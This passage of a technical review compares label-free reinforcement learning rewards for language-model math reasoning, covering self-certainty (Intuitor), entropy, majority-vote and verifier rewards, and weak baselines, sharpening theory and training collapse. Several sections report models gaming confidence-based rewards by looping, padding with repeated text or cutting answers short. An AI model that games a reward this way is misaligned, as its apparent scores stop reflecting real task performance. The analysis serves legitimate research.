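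The scores in the Intuitor paper independently support the criticism of the baselines. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.3% on GSM8K, while the smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 67.3%. The larger model also scored lower on LiveCodeBench (2.6% against 9.3%) and CRUXEval-O (17.8% against 23.6%). Qwen3-14B scored only 48.0% on GSM8K. Rather than being worse at school arithmetic, these larger models could probably solve many of the problems but did not respond to the chat-style prompt in the way the test required. The 7B model's tendency to continue with an unrelated problem is one sign of this.

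MMLU-Pro offers a partial check on the effect of the chat format, because Zhao and colleagues used that benchmark's own prompt format instead. The 7B model's score rose from 49.7% to 51.1% with the verifier and 51.4% with Intuitor. On GSM8K, the gains were 27.6 and 32.0 points, respectively. Some of this contrast is expected, because training on mathematics would not supply the knowledge that MMLU-Pro tests. But the contrast also fits the view that the chat format accounts for a large part of the improvement on other benchmarks.

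One weakness of the audit is that Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not retest the trained models under the better conditions. A few-shot prompt might raise a trained model's score as well as the base model's, which would leave some or all of the improvement intact. They acknowledge that it is not fully fair to compare a trained model without solved examples to a base model with them, but argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat a baseline that requires no training.

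Low starting scores exaggerate the improvement from both methods. They don't bias the comparison between Intuitor and the verifier, because both trained copies started from the same model and were evaluated on the same test. But if most of the available improvement comes from adapting to the prompt, two rewards can produce nearly equal scores even if only one of them is good for improving mathematical ability. Testing the base model and both trained copies with the same few-shot prompt would show how close the two copies' scores remain.

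### Tests by other groups

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (SIF), which proposes a competing reward, includes a broader comparison in mathematics and science. It covers three models trained on MATH and tested on 12 benchmarks, from school word problems to olympiad mathematics and university-level science. The table gives average accuracy over the 12 benchmarks in percent.

| Model | Before training | Intuitor | Majority vote (TTRL) | Verifier |
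|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.02 | 34.48 | 35.56 | 36.09 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.18 | 43.46 | 43.72 | 43.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.68 | 24.91 | 27.07 | 27.55 |

For the two Qwen models, Intuitor achieved roughly nine-tenths of the improvement from verifier-based training. For Llama, it achieved less than a tenth, and the verifier-trained model was ahead on all 12 benchmarks. Majority voting came between Intuitor and verifier-based training for all three models.

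The Llama result conflicts with the one from Zhao and colleagues, who used the same model and the same training problems. In both comparisons, training with the verifier raised accuracy on MATH by 5.8 points. Intuitor raised it by 4.0 points in the original paper and by 0.3 points in the later one. On GSM8K, Intuitor raised accuracy by 3.5 points in the original paper and lowered it by 0.5 points in the later one. The verifier evidently worked in both set-ups, so a general fault in the second is less likely. Intuitor is sensitive to the prompt and the learning rate, so a difference in either could explain the conflict. People who propose a new method also have little incentive to find the best settings for an older one.

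The two methods have close averages for Qwen3-1.7B, but their results on individual tests differ widely. Intuitor was ahead by about 4 to 5 points on two collections of olympiad problems and on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. It was behind by more than 5 points on GSM8K and on two sets of university-level questions, Minerva Math (science and mathematics) and SciBench. On GSM8K, Intuitor reduced the model's accuracy from 88.1% to 82.9%, while training with the verifier left it almost unchanged at 88.2%.

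This result is also relevant to the question of low baselines, because Qwen3-1.7B already answered 88.1% of the GSM8K problems correctly before training and so could clearly handle that test's format. Intuitor still raised its accuracy on the harder olympiad collections by 8 to 11 points. A change in format seems unlikely to explain all of that gain, but the verifier-trained model improved less on the same tests, so it remains unclear what exactly Intuitor changed.

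For Intuitor and the other existing methods, the table uses the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, that had the highest validation accuracy during training. Measuring that accuracy requires problems with known answers, so the Intuitor scores show what self-certainty can achieve when someone with an answer key decides when to stop. The stopping point matters a great deal, because on Qwen3-1.7B validation accuracy fell from 73.43% after 30 updates to zero after 80. Someone without answers would have to pick a stopping point in advance or rely on some other warning sign.

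Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival method in *Two is better than one*, kept close to the original settings but trained for longer. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B, 3B and 7B on MATH with seven responses per problem, the learning rate from the original paper's appendix and a KL penalty of 0.005. Their runs lasted 340 updates, almost six passes through the problems, compared with less than one in the original experiments. By the end, the 1.5B model trained with Intuitor scored 0.0% on GSM8K, while the model trained with reference answers had kept most of its accuracy. Any claim that the two methods perform equally well therefore has to specify the length of training.

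The comparison also needs an estimate of how much results vary between runs. Training depends on random choices, such as the order of the problems and the tokens the model samples, so two runs with identical settings can give different results. Zhao and colleagues report one score for each combination of model and method, without repeated runs. Greedy decoding removes randomness only from the test, not from the training. For what appears to be the same 3B model trained for one pass with the verifier, the paper gives a GSM8K accuracy of 82.6% in the main results and 83.6% in the experiment on combining rewards. The difference may be due to a misprint or a second run. If it is due to a second run, chance alone can move a score by more than Intuitor's lead at 14B on the same benchmark.

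That lead matters because the 14B results are the best evidence that self-certainty still works in larger models. The later comparisons use models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the SIF comparison uses models with at most about 3 billion. Above 7 billion, the only evidence is one run per method by Intuitor's developers.

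## What does the model learn if no one tells it the right answer?

Intuitor's reward never depends on whether an answer is right, yet the model's accuracy rises, at least for a while. One explanation is that the model learns to present its answers in the format the test requires. Another is sharpening, which moves probability onto responses the model already favoured. The third, and the strongest claim, is that the model learns to solve problems it couldn't solve before. All three could contribute to the gain in a single run, so we need to ask how much each one explains in each experiment.

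### Learning the format

With chat-style prompts, Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.2% to 71.1%. Zhao and colleagues report that the untrained model often answered such prompts with repetitive nonsense, and that training sharply reduced this. On MMLU-Pro, which they tested without the chat format, the same model's score rose only slightly, from 29.7% to 31.0%. Most questions on that test have ten options, so the untrained model already did far better than guessing. It evidently had some ability that its GSM8K score did not reflect.

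Training on self-certainty can teach a model to format its answers even though the reward doesn't measure format. Suppose some of the seven responses to a problem ramble and others end with a boxed answer. If those with a boxed answer tend to score higher, training makes the model more likely to end with one. This habit helps on all 7,500 training problems, so every batch pushes the model in the same direction, while learning the answer to one problem doesn't help with the next. This may be why so much of the gain comes in the first ten or twenty updates.

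*No Free Lunch* measures this more directly. The researchers trained several models on MATH with GRPO, using eight responses to each of 128 problems per update and a KL penalty of 0.005. They compared self-certainty with two other rewards, negative token entropy and the average log-probability of the sampled tokens, which they call trajectory-level entropy. They also sorted Qwen2.5-3B's answers to MATH500 by correctness and format. The counts below match the accuracies of their self-certainty run.

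| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | Wrong answer, right format | Wrong answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 169 | 36 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 204 | 2 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 233 | 2 | 261 |

Only right answers in the right format count towards accuracy, which rose from 52.4% to 58.3% over the first 20 updates. Over the same period, the number of right answers in any format went from 291 to 289. On this test, then, better formatting accounts for the whole improvement. By update 40 the model was giving 30 fewer right answers than before training. (The paper's prose puts the total at 235, because its table swaps the totals for right and wrong answers in that row.)

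"Format" here includes giving a final answer before the token limit. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B worked for about 2,900 tokens on a product of eight sines and found the correct value, 9/256. It then began to check the result by another method and hit the limit of 3,072 tokens before giving a final answer. After 40 updates with the token-entropy reward, it solved the same problem in a few lines and boxed the answer.

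A model that already follows instructions should gain little from such training, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's MATH500 accuracy fell from 63.6% to 62.1% after 20 updates with self-certainty and to 49.6% after 80. The researchers conclude that internal rewards do little for instruction-tuned models. But in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Intuitor improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-SFT, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every such model. The format explanation might still apply to these two if they didn't fully follow the test's prompt before training, which a count like the one above could check.

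### Fewer "buts" and "waits"

*No Free Lunch* attributes the later loss of accuracy to the model's declining use of transition words. The researchers list 14 of them, including "but", "wait", "if", "maybe", "check" and "alternatively". The model tends to be uncertain when it writes these words, so a reward for confidence discourages them. At first this stops the model from endlessly rechecking a finished answer. Later, according to the researchers, it also stops the model from reconsidering when it should, which they call overconfidence.

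In one example, the task was to find the remainder when a polynomial of degree 10 is divided by $x^2 - 1$. After 80 updates with the token-entropy reward, Qwen3-1.7B used a quick and valid method, replacing $x^2$ with 1. But it added the coefficients 5, 7, −12, −8 and −5 to get −5 instead of −13, and gave the wrong answer without checking it. Before these updates, the model had found the right remainder but run out of tokens while reconsidering it.

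The next table shows both measurements for training on self-certainty. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH500, then the frequency of transition words, both in percent.

| Model | Start | 20 updates | 40 updates | 60 updates | 80 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 / 0.7 | 58.3 / 0.4 | 52.6 / 0.3 | 49.6 / 0.2 | 45.4 / 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 / 0.5 | 62.1 / 0.3 | 59.1 / 0.3 | 53.4 / 0.2 | 49.6 / 0.2 |
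| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 / 5.4 | 62.1 / 4.4 | 57.1 / 4.1 | 56.3 / 3.8 | 53.2 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 / 5.3 | 57.1 / 4.4 | 52.2 / 4.2 | 51.8 / 4.4 | 52.2 / 4.4 |

Transition words do become rarer, but the timing fits the explanation poorly. The largest drop in all four models came in the first 20 updates, when two of them were still improving. Qwen2.5-3B used these words equally often after 40 and 80 updates, yet lost 7 points of accuracy in between. Qwen3-4B used them equally often after 20 and 80 updates and lost 5 points. The explanation is also hard to refute with such data, because a drop in frequency can be used to explain either a gain in accuracy, through less hesitation, or a loss, through more haste. A better test would be to force the words back into the trained model's responses and check whether accuracy recovers.

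Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had seen far more mathematics in pretraining, didn't decline. Its MATH500 accuracy rose from 53.2% to 63.0% after 20 updates and to 67.0% after 80. The researchers suggest that a model with strong knowledge of the subject needs less deliberation. The initial gain of about 10 points may again come from formatting, since the model started at only 26.5% on the easier GSM8K problems and reached 74.2% after 20 updates. The slower gain afterwards is harder to attribute to formatting.

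The researchers think that a model's token entropy before training determines whether it will benefit from training on self-certainty. To test this, they averaged the weights of Qwen2.5-3B and its instruction-tuned version in various proportions and trained each mixture. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned weights had starting entropies of 0.49 or more and improved. A mixture with 20% had an entropy of 0.44 and barely improved, like the instruction-tuned model itself. But adding instruction-tuned weights should also improve a model's formatting, so the experiment can't separate the effect of low entropy from the effect of having already learned the format. When He et al. used a majority-vote reward, training broke down sooner for base models than for fine-tuned models from the same families, even though the base models had higher entropy. They conclude that entropy alone can't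 predict which models will benefit.

### Random rewards

Zhao and colleagues tested whether any reward would have done as well by training Qwen2.5-3B with a reward of 0 or 1 chosen at random, and the model deteriorated severely. Random rewards give every response an expected advantage of zero, so the updates have no consistent direction. Intuitor's gains on this model therefore did not come merely from running GRPO.

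Zhao and colleagues took the idea from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reported a very different result. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards, and even rewards for wrong answers, produced most of the improvement on MATH500 that correct rewards did. The same rewards often failed on Llama and OLMo models. The effect of an uninformative reward therefore depends heavily on the model, and one control on Qwen2.5-3B doesn't show how the other models that Intuitor improved would respond to such a reward. The control also doesn't test the format explanation. A reward of 1 for any readable boxed answer, right or wrong, would be a better test of it.

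### The best policy under a KL penalty

Sharpening has a more mathematical basis, which begins with the RLIF objective: the average score minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. Take a single query and suppose that the score $u(o)$ of each response stays fixed during training. Define

$$\pi^*(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)\,e^{u(o)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_o \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)\,e^{u(o)/\beta}.$$

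Solving for the score gives $u(o) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)} + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective gives

$$\sum_o \pi(o)\Big[u(o) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)}\Big] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{u/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

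If one response scores 3 points more than another and $\beta$ is 1, the optimum multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^3$, or about 20. With $\beta = 0.005$, a gap of 0.05 multiplies it by about 22,000. Intuitor's runs stop long before such an optimum, and GRPO standardises the scores, so these figures indicate the direction of training rather than its result. The formula also shows that the starting model matters, because a response it would almost never write needs a far higher score than others to become common.

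The formula holds for every fixed reward, including a verifier's. It describes sharpening only if the reward is higher for responses to which the model already assigns higher probability. The average log-probability of the sampled tokens meets this condition when responses have the same length. If three 100-token responses have probabilities in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, using this average as a fixed reward with $\beta = 0.01$ squares the ratio to 36 : 9 : 1.

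### A theorem for majority votes

He and colleagues prove that training with a majority-vote reward leads to complete sharpening, under certain assumptions. Let $p$ be the total probability of all responses that end in the most common answer. Those responses get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the optimum for the current reward changes $p$ to

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

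With $\beta = 1$, a share of 0.40 becomes 0.64. Repeating the training from each new model raises the share to 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97. By the theorem, $p$ converges to 1 and the remaining gap shrinks geometrically, by a factor that approaches $e^{-1/\beta}$ if each update reaches its optimum. In the limit, the model always gives the answer that was most common at the start, even if that answer is wrong. The responses that lead to that answer keep their relative probabilities, so the model still reaches it in varied ways.

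The argument assumes that the most common answer never changes and that every update makes progress. The main text only requires $p$ to increase each time, so $p$ could approach 0.7 without ever passing it. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that each update closes at least a fixed fraction of the distance to $p^*$. The argument also measures the KL penalty from the latest model at each step. If the penalty were measured from the original model, as in Intuitor, the share in the example would stop at 0.64. At $\beta = 0.005$ the choice of reference model makes almost no difference, because a single step to the optimum already puts nearly all the probability on the majority answer.

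He and colleagues checked the assumptions by training on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses per update. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to above 98% after 50 updates. Their usual runs draw only eight responses per problem. A leading answer with a 10% share may not appear among those eight, so the first assumption is much less secure in the usual runs.

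The theorem also treats each problem separately, although the model uses the same weights for all of them. In another check, He and colleagues sampled responses to 1,024 prompts once and made 1,024 small updates with the resulting rewards. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on three mathematics competitions fell to zero. Pure sharpening on those competition problems would have left the model with its original majority answers, some of which were right, so the damage must have involved more than sharpening.

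### Does the argument cover self-certainty?

He and colleagues describe internal rewards in general as sharpening the model's initial distribution. In their appendix, they write most of these rewards in terms of the cross-entropy between the model's distribution and an "anchor" distribution. For most of the rewards written this way, the anchor is sharply peaked and the reward is higher when the model is closer to it. They sketch an argument that these rewards make likely responses ever more likely. The argument requires what they call reward-confidence monotonicity, which means that if the model assigns one response a higher probability than another, that response must also get the higher reward.

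Self-certainty rewards distance from its anchor, the uniform distribution. He et al. acknowledge that it lacks the monotonicity property and "requires separate analysis". For example, suppose the model is writing the last digit of an answer and gives 5 a probability of 0.9 and 6 a probability of 0.1. Self-certainty at that position is the same whichever digit the model samples. If self-certainty over the closing tokens is also the same in both cases, the two responses get equal scores, and the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities at 9 to 1. A reward based on the probability of the sampled tokens would increase that ratio.

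The appendix substitutes self-certainty into the formula for the optimal policy and infers that training encourages answers the model already preferred. The substitution is correct, but it would be equally correct for any other score. It shows that high-scoring responses become more likely, but not that the model already preferred them. The appendix therefore offers a plausible account of sharpening under self-certainty, but no proof comparable to the theorem for majority votes.

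*No Free Lunch* contains a different proof, which concludes that self-certainty training lowers entropy. It assumes that training can adjust the logit of every token in every context independently, and that it moves each logit along the gradient of self-certainty, $p_j - 1/|V|$. To first order, the change in entropy is then proportional to minus the covariance between $p_j$ and $\log p_j$. The covariance can't be negative, because $\log p_j$ rises with $p_j$, so the change in entropy can't be positive. But a step along that gradient optimises the score directly, which Intuitor avoids, so this proof doesn't cover Intuitor either.

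The claim that training on self-certainty sharpens the model's distribution therefore rests on experiments. In *No Free Lunch*, entropy fell steadily with all three rewards. But when He et al. sampled at a temperature of 1.2 with self-certainty as the reward, entropy stayed high and the model did not converge, which suggests that sharpening is not inevitable.

### Training on one problem

He and colleagues also examined sharpening one problem at a time, training a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 random MATH500 problems. Each copy trained for 100 rounds, with eight responses per round. They used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, with the average log-probability of the sampled tokens as the reward, and tracked whether each copy's greedy answer was correct.

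In 22 cases, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong. The outcome mostly depended on whether the response with the highest reward was correct. For the two problems that the model learned to solve, the highest-reward response was usually correct even while the greedy answer was still wrong.

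Training that favours likely responses can change a model's greedy answer, because greedy decoding doesn't always produce the most likely response. Suppose a model begins with method A with probability 0.55 and method B with probability 0.45. After A, two continuations are equally likely, and after B only one is possible. Greedy decoding starts with A, but the most likely full response uses B, with a probability of 0.45 against 0.275 for each of the others. Training can make B more likely than A, which changes the greedy answer to one the model already gave in nearly half of its samples before training.

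He and colleagues then chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. They trained a separate copy of the model on each and tested it on two other problems, the same two whose answers had become correct under direct training. Training reinforced the errors on all six problems, yet the greedy answers to both test problems went from wrong to right. A general rise in confidence may have been enough to cause this, because the model's highest-reward responses to the test problems already tended to be correct. Two problems chosen in this way can't show how often such transfer happens.

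A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. He et al. selected 32 problems for which the model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 updates on these problems with a majority-vote reward, the most common answer was still wrong on all 32, but accuracy on two mathematics competitions improved. The model can't have learned correct answers from this training, so it must have learned something more general, such as better formatting or greater decisiveness, which helped wherever its most common answer was right.

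### Has the model learned to solve anything new?

Sharpening can raise average accuracy a great deal without adding knowledge. For example, a model might face ten problems. On six of them, the right answer is the model's most likely answer, with a probability of 0.4. On the other four, the right answer has a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one has 0.5. A single sample is right 32% of the time. After complete sharpening, the model always solves the first six problems and never the other four, so its accuracy rises to 60%.

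Pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is right, distinguishes sharpening from new ability. In the example, sharpening lowers pass@16 from 99% to 60%. New ability should raise pass@$k$ even for large $k$, because the model would solve problems that it previously failed however often it tried.

*No Free Lunch* cites a finding by Yue and colleagues that training with a verifier improves pass@1 in mathematics and code but does not improve pass@k at larger $k$. If that is right, even a reward based on correct answers mainly makes the model more likely to sample solutions it could already produce, and it would be surprising if self-certainty did more. Zhao and colleagues cite the same work and leave open how far internal rewards can extend a model's reasoning.

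The best evidence that training without answers can go beyond sharpening comes from majority-vote training. He and colleagues trained two models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without the answers, then tested them on the same problems. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 37.3% by majority vote over 1,024 responses. After training, its individual responses were right 48.9% of the time. For the 7B model, the figures were 50.8% and 68.1%. They conclude that the training improved the models' ability.

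This result is in tension with their own theorem. If the majority answers had never changed, accuracy would have levelled off at the original majority-vote figure. Some must have changed from wrong to right during training, probably because updates on one problem affected the answers to others. But beating the original majority vote doesn't require new ability as measured by pass@k. A right answer that appears in 50 of 1,024 samples may lose the vote badly, but the model could already find it. The gain also amounts to only three or four problems for the smaller model and about five for the larger one.

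In their analysis of failures, Zhao and colleagues write that Intuitor implicitly assumes the model has already learned enough about the subject in earlier training to judge its own responses. If it has not, they write, training can collapse at once or after a brief improvement.

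## Why does it collapse later than an entropy reward?

Self-certainty and an entropy reward both favour confident text, and both can raise accuracy early in training. Two research groups found that accuracy on mathematics problems fell sooner with the entropy reward. Zhao and colleagues used identical settings for both rewards, which may suit one reward better than the other. The second group, He and colleagues, tuned the settings for each reward separately, so more than the reward differs between their runs. Because the comparisons have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

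Self-certainty does not last longer on every task. When Jin and colleagues trained a model on programming problems with four certainty-based rewards, accuracy fell most steeply with self-certainty. Any explanation of why self-certainty lasts longer in mathematics must be consistent with this result.

### Entropy and repetition

Zhao and colleagues expected trouble from an entropy reward because it can favor repetition. When a model gets stuck repeating itself, its token entropy is low, because after a few repetitions the next token is almost certain. A model that sometimes loops would therefore get its highest rewards for looping. Qwen2.5-1.5B often repeats itself before training, so they trained it on MATH with negative entropy as the reward. After a few updates, it wrote the same character over and over, whatever the prompt. Its accuracy improved when they used self-certainty instead.

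GRPO makes this kind of collapse fast. Suppose one of seven responses loops and has an average entropy of 0.01, while the other six each average 0.4. The looping response gets an advantage of 2.45, the largest possible in a group of seven, and each of the others gets −0.41. The update makes loops more likely, so the next group probably contains more of them. Once every response loops, there is no better response to reinforce. Zhao and colleagues call this a repetition trap and suggest that a model needs enough supervised training beforehand to avoid it.

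Qwen2.5-3B starts out stronger, and it did not collapse immediately when Zhao and colleagues trained it for two passes through MATH with each reward. Accuracy reached a similar peak with both. It then stayed near that peak with self-certainty, but with the entropy reward it declined steadily and the responses tended to grow longer. Self-certainty does not always keep accuracy stable, however, since in *No Free Lunch* it took the same model below its starting accuracy on MATH500 within 60 updates.

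They also tried rewards computed from the probabilities of the sampled tokens. One was the log-probability of the whole response, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. None of these can be above zero, so extra tokens almost always lower the reward. When they trained the 3B model with this reward, its responses quickly became shorter and its accuracy dropped sharply.

Dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes the direct penalty on length but lets a model raise its reward by adding very predictable text, like the padding under frozen scoring. When Zhao and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with the average, its responses grew longer and training became unstable. They used different models for the sum and the average, so the smaller model's existing tendency to repeat itself may explain some of the contrast.

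### Five rewards on one model

He et al. compared five rewards on the same model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They trained it for one pass (roughly 265 updates) through DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems, averaging over 32 sampled responses to each problem.

Accuracy declined slowly when the reward was self-certainty or a majority vote, and neither run collapsed within the single pass. When the reward was the probability of the whole response, the model became confident but wrote answers that were too short. With negative token entropy or average log-probability as the reward, the model padded its responses with repeated text.

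Using the probability of the whole response as the reward strongly favours short responses, because that probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.3, a response that is ten tokens shorter than another gets about 20 times the reward. He and colleagues suggest that averaging the log-probabilities would probably reduce this bias. Their own run with the average supports that, but the model started repeating itself instead.

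It makes sense that the average log-probability and negative entropy failed in the same way. When a program draws a token $v$ from the next-token distribution $p$, the expected log-probability of that token is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}[\log p(v)] = \sum_v p(v)\log p(v) = -H(p).$$

The log-probability of the sampled token is a noisy estimate of negative entropy at that position, and much of the noise averages out over a long response. The log-probabilities of the sampled tokens don't estimate self-certainty in this way.

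The next table puts the two groups' results together.

| Reward | Zhao and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 3B model stays near its peak for two passes | Slow decline |
| Negative token entropy, averaged | 1.5B model repeats one character; 3B model declines and writes more | Repetition |
| Log-probability of sampled tokens, averaged | 1.5B model writes more; training becomes unstable | Repetition |
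| Probability of the whole response, or its logarithm | 3B model's responses and accuracy shrink | Overly brief answers |
| Majority vote | Not part of this comparison | Slow decline |

The majority-vote result is fairly simple to explain because, as He and colleagues point out, the vote depends on final answers, so a model can't raise this reward by manipulating the probabilities of individual tokens. Self-certainty needs a different explanation because it depends entirely on those probabilities.

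### Where entropy rewards work

Two 2025 papers reported that entropy rewards improve reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues presented EM-RL in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, and Prabhudesai and colleagues presented RENT in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge these gains. Their 3B run with an entropy reward also improved before it declined, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A short run, or one stopped at its best point, can end before the decline begins.

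EM-RL and RENT also use different rewards. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) describes EM-RL's reward as minus the *sum* of the token entropies and RENT's as minus their *mean*. A sum penalises length as well as uncertainty. Suppose one response has 1,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.2, and another has 500 tokens with an average of 0.3. The sums are 200 and 150, so EM-RL ranks the shorter response higher, while RENT ranks the longer one higher because its mean is lower.

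To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues added a reward that depends only on length, $-T/T_{\max}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $T_{\max}$ is the limit. They trained several models on DAPO-17k with GRPO, without a KL penalty, and limited responses to about 4,000 tokens. Accuracy eventually collapsed with every reward that didn't use answers, so they tested each model at its peak validation accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of single responses on six mathematics benchmarks.

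| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.7 | 41.0 | 43.9 |
| Verifier | 51.0 | 62.6 | 47.4 |
| Entropy, summed (EM-RL's form) | 52.2 | 60.7 | 44.4 |
| Entropy, averaged (RENT's form) | 51.2 | 55.7 | 44.0 |
| Length penalty only | 52.7 | 63.1 | 44.7 |

Both entropy rewards improved the Qwen3 models substantially. On the distilled Llama model, the gains were half a point or less, and accuracy collapsed soon after its peak. A fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, got worse from the start with every reward that didn't use answers. The gains from entropy rewards therefore depend heavily on the starting model and on when training stops.

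Among the rewards that don't use correct answers, the length penalty did best on all three models in the table, although it does not measure certainty. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it helped the models finish before the token limit. The starting scores support this, because the 8B model scored lower than the 1.7B model before training. When Zhang and colleagues allowed the untrained 8B model about 8,000 tokens, the share of problems it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 53.4% to 67.5%. Much of the apparent improvement in reasoning probably came from finishing within the token limit.

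With the longer limit for training as well as testing, the averaged entropy reward gave 64.8%, the summed one 67.7% and the length penalty 67.8%. The gap between the averaged and summed rewards shrank from 5.0 points to 2.9. In these experiments, at least part of the advantage of EM-RL's reward over RENT's comes from its penalty on length.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the opposite incentive, with a reward that squares the next-token probabilities and sums them over every position in the response. This measure of confidence is always positive, so every extra token raises the total. Training with it collapsed from the start on every model. A confidence reward that favours longer responses therefore seems especially likely to cause collapse. However, they didn't test a reward for length alone, so it's unclear whether the confidence part mattered.

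Collapse didn't always mean that the model became too certain. The researchers sorted tokens into three groups by how their entropy changed during training, then tracked each group's average entropy. Treating the three averages as coordinates, they measured the volume that each run covered. It was 0.006 when they trained Qwen3-8B to maximise the summed squared probabilities, and 8.125 when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to minimise summed entropy. They interpreted the small volume as stagnation and the large one as a loss of control, but the volumes don't show what caused either failure.

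### Averaging over tokens doesn't explain it

Zhang and colleagues show that length incentives have a large effect on accuracy, but they didn't test self-certainty. Their result can't directly explain why self-certainty collapses later than an entropy reward like RENT's, because both rewards are means over the tokens in a response.

A reward can still favour long or repetitive responses indirectly. If $f_i$ is some feature of response $i$, such as its length, standardised within the group as GRPO standardises the rewards, then

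$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat{A}_i f_i$$

is exactly the correlation between the reward and that feature within the group. A positive correlation between reward and length means that longer responses tend to get higher advantages, even if the reward is an average over tokens. The same calculation applies to repetition and to correctness.

The length plots by Kang and colleagues suggest that longer responses tended to score as more confident by entropy but not by self-certainty. This fits the training results, in which entropy rewards led to longer and more repetitive text.

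These measurements plausibly link the rewards to the way training failed, but they don't establish the cause. Kang and colleagues measured the correlations on a different model, before training on the rewards. Intuitor also lengthens responses, so longer text isn't always a sign of failure, and self-certainty itself rewarded padding when a frozen model did the scoring. A better test would measure how strongly each reward correlates with repetition within groups throughout training.

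### Distance from uniform doesn't explain it either

He and colleagues say the decline is slow because self-certainty "sharpens against a uniform distribution at each position", which makes it less aggressive than maximising probability directly. That could help explain the contrast with a reward based on the probability of the whole response, but not the contrast with an entropy reward. Negative entropy equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U)$ minus a constant, so an entropy reward also encourages the model to move away from the uniform distribution at each position.

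Self-certainty and the entropy reward differ in the direction of the KL divergence, and so in how they weight each token. An explanation based on the uniform distribution therefore has to include a reason why these weights matter.

### Weight on unlikely tokens

Training on self-certainty may collapse later because an entropy reward penalises useful choices that self-certainty mostly ignores. Suppose a correct solution has 100 tokens. At ten positions, the model is split evenly between two reasonable words, and at the other 90 it is almost certain. The average entropy is about 0.07. A 100-token loop has an average entropy near zero, so the entropy reward ranks the loop higher.

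If the very unlikely tokens have the same probabilities in both responses, the ten open choices change the average self-certainty by less than 0.0001 with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. A 1% difference in the probabilities of all the unlikely tokens would change it by about 0.01, at least a hundred times as much. In practice, the difference in score would therefore depend mostly on the unlikely tokens, and the solution would have a reasonable chance of scoring higher than the loop.

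A loop can also come very close to the highest possible entropy reward. Self-certainty has no maximum, so another response can still score higher than a loop.

The clusters found by Zhang and colleagues suggest that an entropy reward would discourage words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "suppose", which were in the group with the highest entropy. Digits and arithmetic operators had low entropy. A model might need the uncertain words to consider another approach or check a result. Penalising them could save time at first but lead to more errors later, although this too is an inference from which words had high entropy.

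The difference in weights is probably not the whole explanation. The example holds the unlikely tokens fixed, but in practice the two measures often move together, so a loop could score very high on both. *No Free Lunch* also found that words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer during training on self-certainty, so this reward does affect the model's open choices. Nor does the difference in weights obviously explain why self-certainty did so badly in the study of programming problems.

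In a comparison relevant to the weights, Zhang and colleagues replaced entropy with a second-order Rényi entropy, $-\log\sum_j p_j^2$, again summed over tokens. Squaring shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones, so this measure depends more on the most likely tokens. For the nearly certain distribution A from the four-token example, the Rényi entropy is 0.06 and the ordinary entropy is 0.17. For distribution B, which has two plausible tokens, they are close, at 0.65 and 0.67. The Rényi version therefore gives a relatively smaller penalty to tokens the model is already sure of, which weakens its length penalty.

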